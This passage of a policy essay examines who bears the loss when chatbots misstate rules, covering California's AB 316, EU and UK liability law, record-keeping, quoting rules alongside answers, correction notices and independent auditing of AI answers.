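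Public law raises a different objection. Many agencies buy their chatbots from outside companies, and if every answer bound the agency, a contractor's programming error could change who gets a pension. Voters have no say over the contractor, though they can remove legislators who pass a bad pension law. The Supreme Court had a similar concern in *Richmond*, where it refused to let an official's wrong advice override a statute.

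This is a good reason to leave the rule alone, but it isn't a reason for the person who asked to bear the loss. Congress could set up a fund to compensate people like Richmond without paying them a pension they aren't entitled to. The agency could then recover the money from the contractor if their contract allowed it. Only a rule-maker should amend the rule, but courts, agencies and insurers can all provide compensation.

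### California's AB 316

California has dealt with one narrow part of the problem. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers both the company that trains a model and the shop that puts it on a website.

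The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. The only attempt it cited was the Air Canada case. It relied on a BBC article that quotes the airline as calling its chatbot a separate legal entity, but those words come from the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument. This misdescription of the ruling helped make the case for a new law, although the law would probably have passed without it.

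Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how their AI systems worked. The final text, amended in September 2025, lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly to blame.

The law bars the shop from arguing that its assistant made up the 60 days by itself. The shop can still argue that no reasonable shop could have foreseen the answer, perhaps because the assistant had answered the same question correctly in a thousand tests. The distinction may be hard to apply, because a good lawyer will try to present the first argument as the second.

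AB 316 doesn't give customers a new claim, so they still have to prove everything that negligence or another claim requires. A committee analysis for the California Legislature gives the hypothetical example of a company whose navigation system injures a pedestrian. If the pedestrian shows that the company designed or tested the system badly, the company can't avoid liability by blaming the AI's "decision" to accelerate. The analysis also notes that defendants in AI cases had mostly relied on other arguments, such as free speech and Section 230, and AB 316 leaves these open.

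AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and no published ruling seems to have applied it yet. In June, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reported that no US court appeared to have decided a case like Moffatt's. The law may have its main effect outside court, by discouraging companies from raising the defence when a customer first complains.

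### Why Europe's new product rules don't help

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive looks more ambitious because it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, counts software as a product, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

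The EU's Product Liability Directive will rarely help someone who got a rule wrong because of a chatbot. A missed refund or tax deduction is pure economic loss, which the directive doesn't cover, as Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains. The directive's introduction also says that information is not a product. If a chatbot misstated a safety rule and somebody got an electric shock, the injury would be a kind of harm the directive covers, but a court would still have to decide whether the software was defective or had merely supplied false information. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

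Britain's strict liability rules are even narrower. The taskforce thinks they typically apply only to AI inside a physical product, so they might cover a faulty robot vacuum cleaner but wouldn't cover most chatbots. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, is reviewing these rules. For now, a customer there would usually rely on contract, misrepresentation or negligence. The taskforce expects developers of general models to be less exposed to liability than the businesses that use them when the harm comes from a use the developers couldn't foresee or the business didn't test properly.

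### Keeping a record of the answer

These claims are unlikely to succeed without evidence of what the chatbot said. Moffatt had a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake, and many people don't take one because they have no reason to expect a dispute. The Administrative Conference of the United States wants agencies to offer users a written record with the date and time, and a notice if the agency reserves the right to depart from the answer.

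Records also protect businesses. They can show that a customer coaxed the AI into a promise or forged a screenshot, and they help identify which customers a mistake affected. In *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects disputes about AI to depend largely on evidence and causation, which makes record-keeping an important safeguard.

US agencies may not have to keep all of this material. In a memo of 21 August 2026, the National Archives told them that using AI doesn't by itself create a federal record. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) lists the factors that matter, including whether the agency relies on the material in a decision, conducts official business with it or circulates it to others. An answer to a taxpayer about a deduction seems to count as official business, but under the memo each agency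 decides.

According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, agencies must keep models and code that people write for them, but needn't keep commercial software such as ChatGPT that they haven't significantly modified. An agency that uses a commercial model might therefore have the answer on file but be unable to run the same version again. The saved answer would prove what one taxpayer read, but the agency would need either the old version or everyone's conversations to find out who else received the same wrong answer.

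### Showing people the rule

An assistant could quote the rule next to its own explanation. If the shop's assistant writes "You have 60 days" directly above "Goods may be returned within 30 days", an attentive customer will see the conflict. Checking might then take five seconds instead of two minutes, or about 14 hours instead of 333 across 10,000 customers. A simple program could also compare the two numbers and block the answer if they differed, before anyone saw it.

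The evidence on links suggests the quotation should be in the answer itself. Air Canada's chatbot and Emma both offered links to the missing information, but users had to suspect a problem before following them. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never checked an answer, and people like them may skip quotations too. A study could measure this by showing half the users the quotation and the other half the link.

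An assistant can also mislead by quotation if it leaves out an exception or quotes a rule from the wrong country. Quotations could also weaken a customer's claim, since a court may decide that nobody could reasonably rely on the assistant's "60 days" with the shop's "30 days" quoted underneath. This seems fair if the quotation is short and clear, but it would be unfair if the shop pasted in four pages of terms.

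Machine-readable official texts would help prevent outdated and wrong-jurisdiction answers. Each rule would be labeled with its start date, end date, territory and exceptions, so software could reject Arizona's old deadline, or an English time limit for a customer in Glasgow. The UK's official legislation website already publishes statutes as structured data, including earlier versions of many. The Canadian service AI Answers, which relies only on official pages, did well in its trials, but the trials had no comparison group that used other sources.

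Such texts wouldn't stop a model from dropping an exception when it shortens a rule. Somebody also has to prepare the labels, and a mistake in them could reach every system that uses them. The rule-maker is best suited to prepare them because it knows what it meant and has the authority to settle doubts.

The Administrative Conference suggests that agencies make important changes to the law easier to find through commercial search engines. This advice, which the Federal Register (2022) printed alongside the Conference's separate chatbot recommendations, predates ChatGPT, but it probably applies to AI systems that search the web. The Conference also suggests summaries by topic, but warns that these can oversimplify the law.

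### Telling people they got a wrong answer

Fixing the assistant doesn't help customers who have already read "60 days". The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to correct a faulty agent quickly, especially if it deals with large numbers of people or vulnerable customers. Its guidance doesn't discuss contacting customers who have already received a wrong answer, but it warns that a business may have to compensate them.

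Whether the shop wants to contact the customers depends on who would pay for late returns. Suppose it discovers the mistake when all 100 customers still have ten days left, and an email would bring them back in time. If the shop would otherwise have to honour the 60 days, the email reduces its bill from $20,000 to $5,000. If it can enforce the written policy, the email raises its bill from nothing to $5,000. A legal duty to tell people is therefore most useful when they have the weakest claims. The email wouldn't save the shop money on customers who had read "60 days" before buying, because the promise might already be part of their contract.

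Email has practical limits too. In its advice on publicising legal changes, the Administrative Conference warns that mailing lists work poorly for large groups and for people whom the rules haven't affected before. People must also know that the list exists and sign up, and if they get too many messages they can miss the important one. A correction to a chatbot's answer can avoid some of these problems by going only to people who asked that question. The developer of a general assistant could add a note to the old conversation, but it would have to search private conversations to find the right ones, so users should be able to refuse.

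Some people will have used the chatbot without leaving contact details, and others will have heard its answer from a friend or a clerk. A public log of corrections could reach at least some of them. The Administrative Conference asks agencies to correct errors promptly and to keep a searchable public archive that identifies and explains the updates. No federal agency had such an archive when Blank and Osofsky did their study, so there is no American evidence from that period on how well one works.

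A useful log entry would give the wrong answer, the correct rule, and the dates on which the tool was wrong. A taxpayer could use it in an audit two years later to support a claim of good faith. Lawyers and letting agents could check whether a mistake had reached their standard forms. Few ordinary users would read the log, so it should only supplement direct notices.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

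Suppose the shop's assistant says "14 days" when the policy gives customers 30. Because of this answer, 200 customers keep $50 goods they would have returned between day 15 and day 30, which saves the shop $10,000. Requiring the shop to honour the statement wouldn't help, since no customer wants a 14-day limit. Compensating customers who relied on the statement would cost the shop $10,000 if all 200 claimed, but they think they have no right to a refund. If only ten find out and claim, the shop pays $500 and is still $9,500 better off. Testing to catch the error would cost the shop $8,000 and eliminate that gain.

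Government agencies have a similar problem. Blank and Osofsky report in *Automating Federal Agencies* that agencies tend to judge their automated tools by user satisfaction surveys instead of checking the legal content. A parent who gets a wrong answer in two minutes, such as that a scholarship is taxable, may well rate the tool highly. They also found that agency lawyers weren't always involved in writing or assessing the answers, and that the people in charge mostly had technical or project management backgrounds.

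Someone therefore has to check the answers without waiting for a complaint. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue for judging AI systems by what they say instead of the damage they cause, because damage is hard to trace and a test based on it misses people who never realise they were misled. They propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. One kind of institution would rule on disputed statements, and another would certify whole systems.

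This works well for the shop's 14 days, because anyone can compare the answer with the policy. It is riskier where the law is unsettled, as with the car salesman's MBA. A body that declared one answer true would in practice be deciding the law without a court's authority. Evans and colleagues recognise that political interests could capture such institutions, or that the institutions could entrench today's beliefs, and they suggest targeting only egregious untruths. On unsettled questions, the body could require the system to say that courts disagree.

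Someone who doesn't profit from the mistake should do the checking. For shops, this could be a consumer regulator that questions their AI assistants, just as Canada's auditors phoned the tax agency. The Competition and Markets Authority already asks businesses to review conversations and check that decisions reflect the right time limits. Reviewers need to read the assistants' answers as well as the refused claims, because a customer who believes the limit is 14 days won't make a claim after that, leaving no refusal to review.

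For government tools with prepared answers, the Administrative Conference recommends publishing all the questions and responses. A legal aid clinic could then read them all and find any that are stricter than the rule before they mislead its clients. A tool that composes its own answers has no such list, so outsiders have to test it repeatedly, in different languages and with different facts. Tenants' groups and benefits advisers have the knowledge and motive to test general assistants, but most would need money. Developers could pay into a common fund without choosing the testers.

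The shop can write to everyone who received the 14-day answer and give them another 16 days from the date of the letter. This restores the time they lost without asking 200 customers to prove what they would have done. After Ann Hansen's case, Congress adopted a similar remedy for people misinformed by Social Security staff, and it could extend that protection to people misinformed by the agency's automated tools.
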